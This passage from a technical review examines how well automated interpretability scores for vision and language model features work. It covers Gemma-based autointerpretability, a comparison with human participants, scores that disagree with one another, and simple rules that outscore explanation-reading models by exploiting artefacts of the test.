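3. For each feature, they take five photographs that excite it strongly. A language model, Gemma, reads the captions and the feature's activation on each patch, from 0 to 10, then guesses what the feature responds to.
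4. Gemma receives captions for ten new photographs, five that excite the feature and five chosen at random. It uses its guess to predict the activation on all 160 patches.
5. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

For one feature found in photographs of birds, Gemma's guess was green vegetation. Gemma predicted an activation of 9 for a patch of tall grass where the real activation was 5, and 0 for a patch of water where it was 2. The correlation over all the patches was still 0.76, because correlation measures whether predicted and real activations rise and fall together, not whether their values match.

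When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score for one set of features fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so Gemma was evidently using the captions. But a low score may be due to poor captions, since Gemma isn't given the photographs. A caption such as "a bird's head", for example, leaves out the details of the beak. Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that newer models could do the whole task directly from the images.

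### A test in which people predicted the map

To compare the score with people's performance, Chiaburu and colleagues asked participants to do the same task with pictures in place of captions. People saw five photographs, each divided into 16 patches, with the feature's activation marked as low, medium or high on each patch. They described the feature, then marked the patches of ten new photographs. The study covered only two features, one for tree branches and one for water, but took people about 25 minutes on average.

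This is one of the few experiments in which people predicted an activation map. The average correlation between their answers and the real map was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Gemma's correlations were higher, at 0.66 and 0.88, although it had only captions.

People and Gemma tended to find the same photographs difficult, with a correlation of 0.62. However, this came from only 14 photographs, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anything from slight to very strong.

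The study also can't show how the score works for features that people can locate but not name, because both features had obvious names. The researchers also excluded participants whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know", which reduced the sample from 21 to 16. This is a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but it could also exclude someone who marked the right patches but couldn't find a word for them.

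### Scores that disagree with one another

Chiaburu and colleagues then scored 27 sparse autoencoders, covering three designs, three vision networks and three collections of photographs. They compared the autointerpretability score with six other measures, including the MonoSemanticity score, which is based on image similarity. The two scores meant to measure interpretability did not correlate with each other, and neither correlated strongly with any of the other measures.

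| | MonoSemanticity score | Autointerpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with the best autointerpretability score | 0.001 | 0.43 |
| Autoencoder with the best MonoSemanticity score | 0.106 | 0.16 |
| Neurons in DINOv2's last layer, bird photographs | 0.060 | 0.28 |
| Autoencoder features from the same layer and photographs | 0.050 | 0.35 |

The first two rows make the conflict look larger than it is. The researchers used a different similarity model for each vision network, so a high MonoSemanticity score may partly reflect the similarity model used to compute it. Another measure, which records how many pairs of features ever appear together, was at its maximum for most of the autoencoders, so it varied too little to show a correlation.

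The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they come from the same layer and the same photographs. Neurons are slightly clearer than sparse autoencoder features by one score and less clear by the other, so a researcher who used only one score could have reached either conclusion.

### Features that people can locate but not name

Suppose a feature responds to the narrow gap between two objects. Its strongest examples might show a gap between bottles, between parked cars and between two people on a bench. Someone who saw the activation maps could notice that the bright patch always falls between things and point to the right place in a new photograph, perhaps without being able to explain why.

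The Machine Interpretability Score would probably be low, because DreamSim compares whole photographs, and a row of bottles doesn't look much like a car park. Clarity might be a little higher because it uses crops, but the crops would still show glass, metal and clothing. The autointerpretability score would depend on whether captions of single patches mentioned the gap. All three scores could therefore be low even though the feature's map was easy to follow.

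The similarity scores are low when a feature's examples look different, and the autointerpretability score is low when captions can't describe the feature. A feature with no name can still have high clarity if it responds to an unusual texture that looks the same everywhere, because its crops will be alike. A low score may mean that a feature is incoherent, or only that the method missed what its examples have in common. Using such a score to choose which groups to display would therefore carry the same risk as removing every group with an unclear feature image.

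High scores can also mislead. If a neuron responds to grass but its strongest examples all show dogs on lawns, the examples will look alike and get high similarity scores. None of these scores measures whether a visualisation helps someone do a job. Barez and colleagues list a separate measure for that, debugging utility, which is how much more often people fix a model's error with an explanation than without one.

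Once a score exists, people can also train networks to do well on it. Dreyer and colleagues added a training penalty that discouraged neurons from responding strongly, which raised the clarity of a ResNet-34 from 45% to 60%. This might well make the neurons easier to understand, but the researchers measured the improvement with their own scores and did not test it with people. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that optimising for their score could produce a network that does well on it but is still hard for people to understand, and that someone might then trust it too much.

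### High scores without reading the explanation

For language models, simple rules can do well on these tests without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined tests on Neuronpedia, a website that collects features from language models. In one common test, a language model receives a description of a feature and a text with some words or word fragments marked, then outputs whether the marked parts fit the description.

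The number of fragments marked in a text helped reveal whether it activated the feature. The software that built the test marked an average of 3.6 fragments in texts that did not activate the feature and 1.9 in texts that did. A rule that only counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time over 500 features, while the language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. (Both figures give equal weight to the two kinds of text.) Chen had told the rule how many marks to expect in the inactive texts. Another rule, which was given only the marks, scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

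Position was also a clue. Most of the active texts were 17 fragments long and centred on the feature's strongest response, so the ninth fragment was usually the right one. In separate tests from OpenAI, the five texts that activated each neuron most always came first. Predicting activity for those five and none for the others gave a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4, which had read the explanations but not seen the order.

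The language models did not necessarily rely on counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the test so that counting marks no longer helped, the accuracy of one of the original scoring models hardly changed. Chen also did not find that the clues had changed how the features ranked. But a score of 84% is much weaker evidence for an explanation if a rule that ignores the explanation can score 97%.

Chen studied only language models, but the autointerpretability score for images has a similar weakness. Its test mixes five photographs that activate the feature with five random ones. Suppose there were only two photographs of four patches each, with real activations of (8, 8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0). Predicting 4 for every patch of the first and 0 for every patch of the second gives a correlation of 0.58 with the real activations, higher than the average for any of the 27 autoencoders. This prediction identifies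 the right photograph but not where in the photograph the feature responds.

It would help to follow Chen's recommendation to report how well the predictions do within each text, or here within each photograph. Chiaburu and colleagues already scored photographs separately when they compared Gemma with people, so they could do the same for their main results. Chen also recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the explanation. For the Machine Interpretability Score, researchers could replace the strong reference images with photographs from the middle of the neuron's range, as Colin and colleagues did with people, and see how much of the score remains.
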